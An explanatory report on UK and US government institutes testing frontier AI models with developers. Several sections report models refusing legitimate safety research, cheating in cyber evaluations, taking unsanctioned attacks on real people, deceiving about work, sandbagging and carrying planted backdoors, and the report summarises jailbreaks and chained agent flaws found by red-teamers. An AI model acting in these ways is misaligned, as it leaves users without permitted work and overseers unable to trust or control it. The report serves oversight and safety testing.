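# Joint testing of frontier AI models by governments and developers: what unexpected behaviours it looks for and how reliably it finds them

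## What joint testing is and what counts as unexpected

The UK and US governments work with AI companies to test the companies' frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day, often before public release. On 5 May 2026, Microsoft announced new joint testing agreements with both governments. In *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*, Microsoft committed to working with US government scientists on tests that "probe unexpected behaviors" and ways a system can be misused or fail.

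The promise is mostly about method. Microsoft and the US scientists are to develop shared frameworks for deciding what to test and how to judge it, datasets of test material, and set workflows that another team could repeat. Microsoft gave no dates, named no models and did not define "unexpected". Its UK agreement instead covers dangerous capabilities, the safeguards against them, and how conversational AI deals with users in sensitive situations.

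In joint testing, government and developer researchers test the same model under an agreement and share some access, methods or results. Two government bodies do most of this testing.

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) is a research organisation inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* justified creating it by arguing that developers' own safety research follows no common standard, and that only governments can run tests involving national security because these need very sensitive knowledge. Besides Microsoft, the institute works with Anthropic and OpenAI in what its *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* calls "voluntary collaborations".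 It also works with Google, and was testing the company's Gemini 4 Argon in October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Companies can decline to take part, as Anthropic did with its Mythos 5.1 model in September 2026, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. A month earlier, the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026).

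The American counterpart is the Commerce Department's Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) describes as an independent division. It started as the US AI Safety Institute and became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements in August 2024, as legally non-binding memoranda of understanding, according to Jackson (2024) in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*. Those partnerships continue under updated memoranda, a spokesperson told Axios for *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026, which brought in all five companies that Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts as major American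 frontier labs.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. The figure comes from *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement by NIST, the standards agency that housed the centre at the time. It is of limited use because NIST did not separate pre-release tests from post-release ones or say how many looked at behaviour at all. The announcement concerned capabilities and risks that bear on national security, and the phrase about unexpected behaviours appears only in Microsoft's text of the same day.

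### From what a model can do to what it does

In April 2024, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran a baseline exercise on publicly available models, covering cyber attacks, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems. That same month, the UK and US institutes agreed to develop tests together, and by November UK AISI could report several joint exercises.

NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* describes a joint test of a model released on 22 October 2024. The test covered four domains: biological capabilities, cyber capabilities, software and AI development, and the strength of the safeguards. The institutes ran separate but complementary tests during a limited period of access and gave Anthropic their findings before the release. They asked the model questions and had it work as an agent, using software tools over many steps to finish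 a task. Scientific experts watched it operate, and other specialists did red-teaming, which is deliberately trying to make a system fail to learn how it fails. The institutes compared the model with the previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview.

| Tester and task | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public cyber challenges, share solved | 32.5% | 35% |
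| UK: "apprentice"-level cyber tasks, from a set of 47 challenges | 36% | 29% |
| US: improving a machine-learning model (100% = best human improvement) | 57% | 48% |
| UK: software engineering tasks, success rate | 66% | 64% |
| UK: general reasoning tasks, success rate | 47% | 35% |

Some of these gaps are small enough to be noise, and the institutes called the findings preliminary. The US testers found that the model mostly scored well below human experts on multiple-choice biology research questions, though at times it scored above them when it could use specialist software. Both teams got past the versions of the safeguards they tested, the US team in most cases and the UK team routinely.

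From these tests, a government can learn how much the model could help someone with bad intentions. No test in the four domains examined what the model would do of its own accord. The closest they came was having an expert watch the model work, since the expert could in principle have noticed something odd.

UK AISI's research areas now include alignment, which it describes as how reliably AI systems behave as intended, and control, the problem of overseeing systems that may not. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models would sabotage AI safety research when ordinary research work gave them the chance. It did not test skill as such. By August 2026, after the institute disclosed that two models had taken deceptive actions during a cyber test, Narayan told The Indian Express that identifying new behaviour of this kind "is exactly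 what AISI was set up to do". The original case for founding the institute rested more on national security and common standards, so its job, or at least the public description of it, has grown.

### Capability, propensity and safeguards

A capability is what a model can do when it tries. A propensity is how often it does something without being told to in a given situation. Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring that stop a model from doing harmful things or helping people do them. Testers need different evidence for each.

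- To test capability, hand the locksmith a difficult lock and time how long it takes to open.
- To test propensity, leave the locksmith alone in a customer's house with the desk drawers unlocked, and see whether the drawers stay shut.
- To test safeguards, send a stranger to the shop who claims to have lost the keys to a house that is not his, and see whether anyone asks for proof of address.

A model's capabilities predict very little about what it will choose to do. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) illustrates this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average, the options pay $10, $15 and $5. A model that calculates these averages perfectly may still take the certain $10, because its choice also depends on its attitude to risk. The researchers therefore measure propensities, or what a model tends to do, separately from capabilities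 to predict behaviour.

In principle, testers could look for a propensity inside the model's workings. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that those workings are currently too poorly understood for rigorous safety assessment, and that practically all useful assessment relies on behaviour. Testers therefore have to create situations in which the model has an opportunity to misbehave and observe what it does.

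Developers frequently give CAISI versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what the models can do. This improves the capability test, but the results cannot be assumed to hold for the product customers use, which has its safeguards on and may have different propensities.

### The parts of a test

A few terms recur in every account of this work.

- *Run*: one attempt by a model at one test task.
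- *Transcript*: the full record of a run, with its messages, actions and any visible reasoning.
- *Scaffold*: the software around a model that gives it tools, instructions and an environment to act in.
- *Snapshot*: a saved version of a model, possibly different from the version that the company later releases.
- *Chain of thought*: the reasoning text that a model writes while working on a task.
- *Evaluation awareness*: a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test.

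The UK sabotage study used all of these. Souly and colleagues tested a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 alongside three other models. They built a scaffold that imitated Anthropic's coding tool as the company's researchers might use it, then read a portion of the transcripts by hand. They could also read the Anthropic models' full chain of thought, which they searched for signs of evaluation awareness.

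### New rates and new kinds

Unexpected behaviour is something a model does that its developer neither intended nor predicted, whether or not it causes harm. The institutes found the safeguard failures of 2024 consistent with earlier research on other systems, so those failures were unwelcome but not very surprising. An out-of-scope action is one that the task's rules or the model's operator did not allow. Cheating means reaching a task's goal through such an action or a forbidden shortcut. None of these terms implies that the model acted with intent.

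A developer can fail to predict a behaviour in two ways. It may know about a kind of failure but misjudge how often it happens. For example, cheating on programming tasks is an old problem, but developers still have to find out whether a new model cheats in one run out of a thousand or one out of five. Or the behaviour may be of a kind that nobody had written down, so nobody had asked how often it happens.

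A benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them, works well for measuring known failures. Suppose testers give a model 1,000 runs with an opportunity to cheat, and a reliable scorer finds cheating in 30. The estimated rate is 3%, with a margin of error of about one percentage point. The testers can then run the same benchmark on the next model and compare the results. How well this rate predicts behaviour outside the test depends on how closely the tasks resemble real use.

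A benchmark can miss an unlisted behaviour because its tasks never create the situation in which the behaviour appears, or because its scorer has no category for it. For example, a cyber challenge may require the model to find a hidden string of text, while the scorer checks only whether the string is correct. A model that gets the string by breaking the rules receives full marks, so the results count the behaviour as skill. Someone may still notice it by opening the right transcript or questioning a suspiciously good score, but that depends on luck or on work outside the benchmark.

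CAISI itself acknowledged in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduced draft guidance in January 2026, that automated benchmark evaluations "cannot meet all AI evaluation objectives". The best-practice document of the international testing network NAAIMES (2026) likewise leaves out red-teaming and the testing of agents. Those omissions are reasonable in guidance on automated tests, but they mean that the best-codified practice covers the part of the work least likely to reveal a new kind of behaviour.

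Microsoft's comparison of its work with the US scientists to stress-testing airbags, seatbelts and brakes has the same limit. Engineers know what an airbag is for and can list most of the ways it fails, but no such list exists for a general-purpose model, because its users can put it into more situations than any developer can foresee. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, concludes that even developers often find it difficult to predict how models will behave. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), unexpected propensities and capabilities often come to light only after a system is in use.

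Once testers notice an unlisted behaviour, though, they can add it to the list and measure how often it occurs. Souly and colleagues tested for sabotage and confirmed none, but they saw two Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the snapshot of Opus 4.5, frequently refuse to help with legitimate safety research. Their scenarios already varied the purpose of the research, the activity involved, whether the work might replace the model, and whether the model was working alone, so they could count refusals under each condition. The purpose mattered most. The models refused far more often when the research was meant, for example, to reduce a model's self-preservation than when it was general work such as improving mathematical performance. The threat of replacement made no difference overall.

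Whether the refusals were unexpected in the strict sense depends on what Anthropic had predicted. An outside tester can usually learn that only by asking the company, which is one practical argument for joint testing. One of the UK researchers also met a refusal outside any test, after asking Sonnet 4.5 in an ordinary chat to help format text that described the study's scenarios. The model said it did not want to assist with research involving deception or the measurement of harmful capabilities.

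## Deciding which kinds of behaviour to look for

Testers need a list of behaviours to look for, even an incomplete one, because they must build each test around some situation and decide what to check afterwards. They look for about nine kinds of behaviour: capabilities that exceed predictions, cheating and other out-of-scope action, deception, sabotage, deliberate underperformance, refusal of legitimate work, safeguards that fail in combination, behaviour planted through the training data, and harmful conduct towards users.

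### A capability that exceeds predictions

Testers see an unexpected capability in a transcript when the model completes a task they expected it to fail, or completes it by a method they had not considered. These capabilities matter because companies and governments choose safeguards based on what they believe a model can do. To find them, testers need tasks so hard that they expect the model to fail.

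UK AISI has twice underestimated how quickly frontier models are improving at cyber attacks. In November 2025 it estimated that the length of cyber tasks these models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded the new trend too, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. One reason may be that developers are not training for this skill specifically. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests, UK AI Security Institute* reported that the institute thinks cyber capability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy. If so, a developer's training goals are a poor guide to its models' cyber capability.

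The AI Security Institute's hardest tests use cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks that a model tries to break into. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a range that simulates a small, poorly defended network with a deliberate vulnerability. The institute found that a later version of the model completed it in 6 of 10 attempts and also solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10, which left the institute with no unsolved range.

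### The Zero Energy range

The replacement, Zero Energy, took five months to build. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The American security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its security design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as having "no intentionally planted route to compromise". The NCSC's review found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

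The testers gave three OpenAI models a single objective: to obtain a credential for the research network's administrator account. The models had no hints, passwords or internet connection. UK AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, and its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer", according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

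| Model | Successes in completed runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

Mathur notes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that an unrelated infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. The five hours reported in many headlines was GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, about a third of the median time. Twelve successes in twelve runs is strong evidence but doesn't prove that success is nearly certain, because at 95% confidence the true success rate could be as low as about 78%.

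The two Astra models also worked in a way that UK AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. They formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned from different systems and built or repaired their own tools, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range, NCSC urges orgs to revisit*. UK AISI took this as a sign of stronger autonomous problem-solving. The design of the range could explain at least part of the difference, because earlier models were tested on ranges with planted weaknesses and had less need to do research. But GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt at the same range, which had no planted weakness, and this suggests that the models themselves have changed too.

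The institute's abstract names the three models but doesn't specify their versions. OpenAI said the testers had a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. Diario TI dates that test to 10–13 November. OpenAI published its system card, the safety document that accompanies a release, on 17 November, and UK AISI published its findings two weeks later, on 1 December. GPT-6 Astra had been out since September.

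Several of the caveats make the result less alarming for a real company. The institute tested the models with their cyber safeguards switched off. The network had automated protection but no security team watching it. One standard Windows defence was off because it clashed with the simulation software, and the systems lacked security updates from September onwards. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users.

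The most awkward caveat is that the test's builders misconfigured a router, which unintentionally let the models reach internal systems from their starting machine. UK AISI nevertheless calls its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post, because better scaffolds, larger budgets or human help could improve the results. That description is fair for the test as it ran, but less obviously so for the test as designed, since nobody yet knows how often the models would succeed from the outside. The next version will correct the error and try both starting positions.

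Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, said the result doesn't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation or show that a model could evade a capable security team. He also thought the simulated network might be more secure than many real ones. The security company Irregular ran tests on real software and hardware. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra had a 39% success rate on "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any challenge in the top "Elite" category.

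Whether Zero Energy was strictly unexpected behaviour is debatable. OpenAI had already placed both Astra models at the "Critical" cyber level of its risk framework. It defines that level partly as the ability to carry out novel attacks on hardened targets "given only a high level desired goal", which nearly describes what happened. OpenAI had therefore roughly predicted the behaviour, while the government institute had not, or at least had not expected it in 2026.

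### Rule-breaking, deception and sabotage

A model can earn full marks by cheating, and its transcript might show it reading an answer key or attacking a machine outside the exercise. Cheating invalidates the measurement. It can also hurt outsiders when the model has real access, as it did in July 2026, when agents being tested at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Testers look for cheating by leaving a forbidden shortcut open and then checking the model's method as well as its result. AISI has found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. In separate simulations, it found that GPT-6 Astra made unsanctioned supply-chain attacks, which reach a target through software or suppliers it trusts, more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

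Deception shows up as a mismatch between what a model says it did and its recorded actions. For instance, it might tell the user that it ran the safety checks when its list of actions contains none. Users and testers both make decisions based on such reports. A task with an impossible step is a good test for deception, because the model has to either admit the failure or hide it. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception". UK AISI also has a benchmark for a simpler form of deception, which tests in five languages whether an AI system discloses what it is when asked.

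Sabotage of assigned work is harder to spot because it resembles incompetence. The transcript may contain code that runs but has a small fault, or an experiment that leaves out the most revealing cases. A company that uses a model for its own research could build on the flawed work for months. Testers can look for sabotage as Souly and colleagues did, by varying the model's reasons to damage ordinary work and checking whether the faults change with them.

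Sandbagging is when a model deliberately underperforms on a test. A sandbagging model gives wrong answers to questions it can answer correctly elsewhere, and its visible reasoning may mention what a high score would lead to. Sandbagging undermines every other capability result, because a failure like GPT-5.6 Sol's on Zero Energy shows a lack of capability only if the model was trying. Testers can look for sandbagging by comparing a model's scores when it has a reason to hide its ability with its scores when it doesn't. In December 2025, UK AISI evaluated ten detection methods in an auditing game, where one team hides a behaviour in some models and another team tries to find it.

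### Refusals, safeguards and conduct towards users

Testers can easily spot an outright refusal in a transcript, unlike help that the model has quietly weakened. Refusals matter when they block useful work, such as the safety research that a snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 often declined, and testers can count them by sending legitimate requests that resemble harmful ones. Deciding which refusals are mistakes is harder. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of cyber jailbreaks, which are attempts to get around a model's safeguards, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results don't measure how many legitimate requests GPT-6 Astra refuses. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of cyber requests from accounts it considers higher risk, so an honest security worker with such an account may get a refusal that is unwelcome but intended.

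Safeguards can also fail when features are combined. A model may pass separate safety tests of its memory, web browsing and file handling, then give harmful help when a user has all three switched on. Each conversation may look harmless, so a reader might need several transcripts to see the problem. OpenAI has worked on this by improving how its safeguards handle context from more than one conversation. Red-teamers need the complete product to test for such failures, and even then they cannot try everything, because ten features that a user can switch on or off give 45 pairs and 1,024 possible settings.

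Hidden behaviour planted through training data is the kind that ordinary testing is most likely to miss. Someone adds material to the data that makes the model behave normally until it meets a particular trigger, so tests without the trigger show nothing unusual. An outsider can do this without breaking into the company that builds the model, and work by UK AISI, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute suggests it may be easier than previously believed. Inspecting the training data or the model's inner workings is more likely to reveal the behaviour than asking the model more questions. Microsoft says its joint work with the US centre builds on its own tools for detecting compromised models at scale.

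A model can harm users even when nobody is attempting an attack and the user is satisfied. A flattering model praises a bad plan or abandons a correct answer because the user objected. Testers can check for this by asking the same question with and without the user's opinion. UK AISI has found that the phrasing of the user's message affects how much a model flatters, so a rate measured with one wording may not hold for another. A model encourages a delusion more gradually, agreeing slightly more with each reply, so testers can detect the pattern only in a long conversation. OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update over flattery in 2025, which shows that this kind of behaviour can reach a released product.

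### Where the list comes from

Testers derive some of these kinds of behaviour from threat models. Building a threat model means starting with a harm that somebody could cause, working back to the steps it would take, and asking which of those steps a model could perform. OpenAI's Critical level grew out of concern about cyber attacks. Its wording is specific enough to test, and Zero Energy could almost have been built from it.

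Testers choose other kinds of behaviour to look for based on earlier failures. OpenAI reruns jailbreaks from previous testing periods to make sure GPT-6 Astra resists them. In UK AISI's July incident, Anthropic's Mythos 5 pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack, and by the end of September the institute had published simulations of the same kind of attack by an OpenAI model. The institute acted quickly, but testers can use this approach only after something has gone wrong.

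The remaining source is free exploration, where testers give a model room to act and see what it does. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute put OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, in a sandbox (a closed-off environment meant to contain it) and asked what it could learn about its surroundings. Despite the institute's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A benchmark could now test for each of these behaviours, but a test designer would have needed imagination to think of all three beforehand.

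### Whether a list finds only what is on it

Testers who work from a list may find only what is on it, and there is some evidence that this happens. In December 2025, UK AISI's first *Frontier AI Trends Report* said that none of the models tested had shown harmful or spontaneous behaviour, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. Seven months later, the institute reported cheating in every one of its cyber evaluations. Newer models may cheat more, but some earlier models may also have cheated when nobody was looking for it.

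But several of the surprises so far came from tests for something else. The Astra models' research behaviour appeared in a test of whether they could obtain a credential. Souly and colleagues found refusals while looking for sabotage. Even the router error in Zero Energy, which a review of the range had missed, was found in a test of the models. In each case the testers set the goal but let the model choose how to reach it, and someone then looked at more than the score.

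So the objection applies more strongly to automatic scoring than to listed tests. It still has some force against listed tests, because even people who carefully read transcripts from a cyber range will not learn how the model treats a lonely user.

The weakness of exploration is that it finds behaviours without measuring their rates. The OpenClaw exercise showed that an agent can work out who is testing it, but one deployment cannot show how often agents do so or whether the next model is worse. The results also depend heavily on who is exploring, which fits badly with the repeatable workflows that Microsoft and the US centre have promised. It is probably better to use listed tests to measure rates, leave the route unspecified wherever possible, and keep some testing time for work with no hypothesis. None of the institutes has said how much of its testing time it spends on work without a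 hypothesis.

### What governments look for first

Government testers prioritise capabilities that could cause mass harm. AISI describes its evaluations in much the same terms as its 2024 baseline exercise, and the American centre has similar priorities. Zero Energy shows the advantage a government has in this work, since few developers could have got a national cyber security agency to review a practice network.

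The institute's change of name in February 2025 was consistent with this. TechRadar's *UK renames AI Security Institute, drops "safety" in pivot to cybersecurity* contrasted security, which centres on attacks and crime, with safety, which also covers misinformation and effects on society. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work would not change.

Since AISI was renamed, its Red Team's posts have shifted towards what models do of their own accord, which is not the direction the new name suggested. The six posts published between February and October 2025 deal with safeguards, security flaws, data poisoning and openly released models. Five of the seven since then are about models' own behaviour, including cheating, sabotage and unsanctioned attacks. Those behaviours became a security matter once agents could break into networks.

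Developers remain mostly responsible for testing for flattery and excessive refusals. UK AISI studies how chatbots influence people, and its agreement with Microsoft covers users in sensitive situations, but this is general research more than a check on each new model. Developers are better placed to do the routine testing because they have the conversations of millions of users, and flattery often shows only across many conversations. They also have to decide how cautious a product should be, and a government that set the acceptable refusal rate for a commercial chatbot would be making that decision for the company. However, users often like flattery, so developers have less commercial reason to look for it than for almost any other behaviour on the list.

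## Dividing the work between government and developer researchers

Developers do most of the testing of their own models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, published on 24 July, the model's release date, says that the company ran most of the tests in-house. Government testers have less time and fewer people, so their work adds most where they have knowledge or abilities that the developer lacks.

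### What each side has

Only a developer can follow a model through its training. Anthropic found Opus 5 slightly more condescending towards users than its other recent models, though less so than earlier snapshots of Opus 5. An institute with a single snapshot would have seen the condescension but not that it had decreased. Anthropic also reviewed material from the model's training and examined its internal workings, partly to look for considerations that did not appear in its visible reasoning.

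Developers also know how people use their models, and some tests can't be run without users' conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes one such test, called deployment simulation, which forecast how often GPT-5.6 Sol would break each of OpenAI's content rules. OpenAI took past ChatGPT conversations with GPT-5.5, had the new model write a new final reply to each, and labelled these replies automatically. To check the method, OpenAI ran the same simulation on GPT-5.5 and compared the forecasts with that model's actual record. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.2, which is good for such rare events.

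Large volumes of use matter because some unexpected behaviour is very rare. When Anthropic monitored its internal use of Opus 5, it found attempts to get around safety filters or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of outputs. One of UK AISI's tests of the same model had 1,482 runs. If the behaviour were as rare there, the institute would have had at most a 14% chance of seeing it once or more.

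Money also affects how the work is divided. OpenAI ran automated searches for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6, meaning jailbreaks that work for many different requests. The searches used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours, or about 80 years, of computing time on one Nvidia A100 chip.

Governments have knowledge that companies cannot easily hire. Microsoft makes much the same argument about national security testing as the UK government did when it founded its institute. Anthropic has worked on nuclear safeguards with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, and describes the project as combining the government's domain expertise with industry's technical capabilities. A company's chemists can judge whether a model's answer is correct, but they may not know whether it contains the information a weapons programme would be missing.

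A government institute can also compare models from rival companies. Anthropic's audit compares Opus 5's behaviour with that of other Claude models, and OpenAI's alignment tests compare GPT-6 Astra mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers of the two system cards cannot tell which company's model behaves better. Souly and colleagues tested models from both companies in the same scenarios in their sabotage study. The comparison was still uneven, because they had the full chain of thought for the Anthropic models but not for OpenAI's GPT-5.

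Finally, an institute has no product to sell, but it needs companies to keep giving it models, which limits its independence in a different way.

### The steps of a joint test

The companies' accounts and system cards describe roughly the same sequence, although the parties often overlap or repeat steps.

1. The two sides agree on the scope. When UK AISI attacked OpenAI's biological safeguards, OpenAI's policies defined what counted as misuse. For Opus 5, Anthropic left UK AISI to decide which behaviours to examine.
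2. The developer hands over a snapshot, sometimes in several versions with different safeguards. UK AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Opus 5 against the released versions of four other Claude models, so the comparison was not quite like for like.
3. Both sides test in parallel. The institute runs its own tasks while the developer works through a much longer programme.
4. The testers share their findings, ideally while they are still working. During the 2025 collaborations, OpenAI and UK AISI met about once a week, and Anthropic kept daily channels open with both institutes at critical times.
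5. The developer repairs the fault, which may mean changing the product, retraining a filter or enforcing a policy differently.
6. The testers try again on the repaired version, and the two sides repeat the cycle for as long as they have time.
7. The developer summarises the work in its system card. The institute may publish its own account too, as UK AISI did for Zero Energy.

Steps 4 to 6 suit safeguards much better than propensities. A company can change a filter in a day, but it usually has to train a model further to change what the model tends to do. OpenAI knew before releasing GPT-5.6 that the model went beyond its users' intentions more often than GPT-5.5 did, but released it on 9 July, noting that the absolute rates were low. A large improvement came only with the next flagship, GPT-6 Astra, eight weeks later.

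### OpenAI's collaboration with both institutes

ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI released in July 2025, carries out tasks for a user. It has a remote web browser, a terminal for running code, and connections to outside services such as Google Drive. An attacker who took control of it could therefore use these tools as well as extract harmful answers.

CAISI had early access to the agent, which helped its team learn how the system worked, and later red-teamed the released version. It found two previously unknown security flaws, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025). Under certain circumstances, the flaws could have let a sophisticated attacker remotely control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in.

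At first CAISI thought the flaws in ChatGPT Agent were useless to an attacker because OpenAI's other protections blocked their use. It later found that an attacker could exploit them by combining them with a weakness specific to AI agents, and the resulting attack worked about half the time. CAISI's team included specialists in both cybersecurity and AI agents, and it used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. A team with only one of those specialisms might well have dismissed them as harmless.

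OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of the report. Since CAISI was attacking the released product, OpenAI's own testing before the launch had apparently missed both flaws. VentureBeat reports that in that earlier testing, 16 outside researchers with doctorates relevant to biosafety submitted 110 attacks, of which 16 exceeded OpenAI's risk thresholds. But people with that training would be unlikely to look for a flaw that lay partly in conventional software.

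From May 2025, UK AISI red-teamed the safeguards meant to stop ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. The institute made more than a dozen detailed reports. Some led to changes in the product, others to changes in how OpenAI enforced its policies or to further training of the classifiers, the models that check messages for harmful content. Testing the complete product was especially useful because it exposed configuration faults that let harmful material pass without triggering moderation.

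OpenAI gives no repair times for these faults, saying only that the cycle of attack and repair continued through both releases, in July and August. OpenAI's own staff and other outside partners spent more than 5,000 hours testing its biological safeguards over three campaigns, and UK AISI still found faults worth fixing. It is harder to say how dangerous those faults were, because UK AISI had access that no real attacker would have, and OpenAI notes that malicious users would have found some of the failures much harder to reach.

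By the end, UK AISI thought the full system was substantially stronger. Finding a universal jailbreak now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have noticed and banned a real attacker before the jailbreak was ready. This judgement is useful evidence because it came from the people attacking the system, although OpenAI published it.

### Anthropic's classifiers

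Anthropic published its own account on the same day, 12 September 2025. It had given CAISI and UK AISI several versions of its Constitutional Classifiers, which detect and block jailbreaks, to attack on models including Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.1. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists five kinds of result:

- hidden instructions that misled early versions of the classifiers, a fault Anthropic has since patched;
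- a universal jailbreak that exposed a weakness in the design of the safeguards;
- harmful requests in disguised form, which led Anthropic to improve its detection;
- universal jailbreaks tailored to Anthropic's particular defences, which showed it where its filters were blind;
- an automated system that turned a weak jailbreak into an effective universal one, which Anthropic was still using to improve its safeguards.

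The design weakness was the most important finding. Anthropic restructured its safeguards rather than blocking only that one jailbreak, because it expected others of the same type to follow. It does not say how long the redesign or any other repair took. It also credits the findings to "government red-teamers" as a group, so readers cannot tell which institute made each one.

The testers found faults both before and after deployment. The faults they found afterwards had got past Anthropic's own checks and the institutes' earlier work, so they are the best evidence of what pre-release testing missed. Anthropic doesn't say how many there were. It does explain how the institutes' work complemented its public bug bounty, which pays people who report faults. A bounty brings in many varied reports, whereas a small expert team that spends months on a system can find subtler faults. The institutes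 also questioned Anthropic's assumptions about how much evidence it needed and how quickly it could respond to an attack.

Almost everything public about these collaborations comes from the two companies. UK AISI's short post and NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) both refer readers to the companies' blogs for the details. The accounts are believable, since neither company had an obvious reason to invent faults in its own product, but each chose which faults to describe. The accounts also deal almost entirely with deliberate attacks. They show that the CAISI and UK AISI teams could find weaknesses in safeguards and help fix them. Evidence on whether the same arrangement works for behaviour that no attacker has induced has to come from the system cards of 2026.

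### Who tested what in 2026

The institutes have moved, unevenly, towards testing behaviour. In February, Anthropic listed biological red-teaming with CAISI in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. In the system card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI reported that CAISI had tested the model's biological and cyber capabilities and that UK AISI had tested its cyber capabilities. By July, UK AISI was also testing both companies' models for misaligned behaviour.

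| Model | What government testers examined | Examples of what the developer examined | Where the government findings appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | CAISI: biological risks | Virology tasks and trials of how much the model helps people | A section naming CAISI |
| GPT-5.5 | CAISI: biology and cyber; UK AISI: cyber | Cyber challenges and a cyber range | Sections naming each institute |
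| GPT-5.6 | UK AISI: alignment, monitorability and safeguards | Simulated deployment, jailbreaks and dangerous capabilities | Sections naming UK AISI |
| Claude Opus 5 | UK AISI: cyber ranges, research sabotage and refusals | Behavioural audit, training data, internals and internal use | In the card, in UK AISI's own words |
| GPT-6 Astra | UK AISI: cyber ranges and unsanctioned attacks | Obeying restrictions, deception and simulated deployment | In UK AISI's own publications |
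| Claude Mythos 5.1 | UK AISI: no pre-release test | Cyber capabilities | No pre-release findings from UK AISI |

*Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from UK pre-release testing caused concern in Whitehall and at the institute. Anthropic pointed to its internal tests of the model's cyber capabilities.

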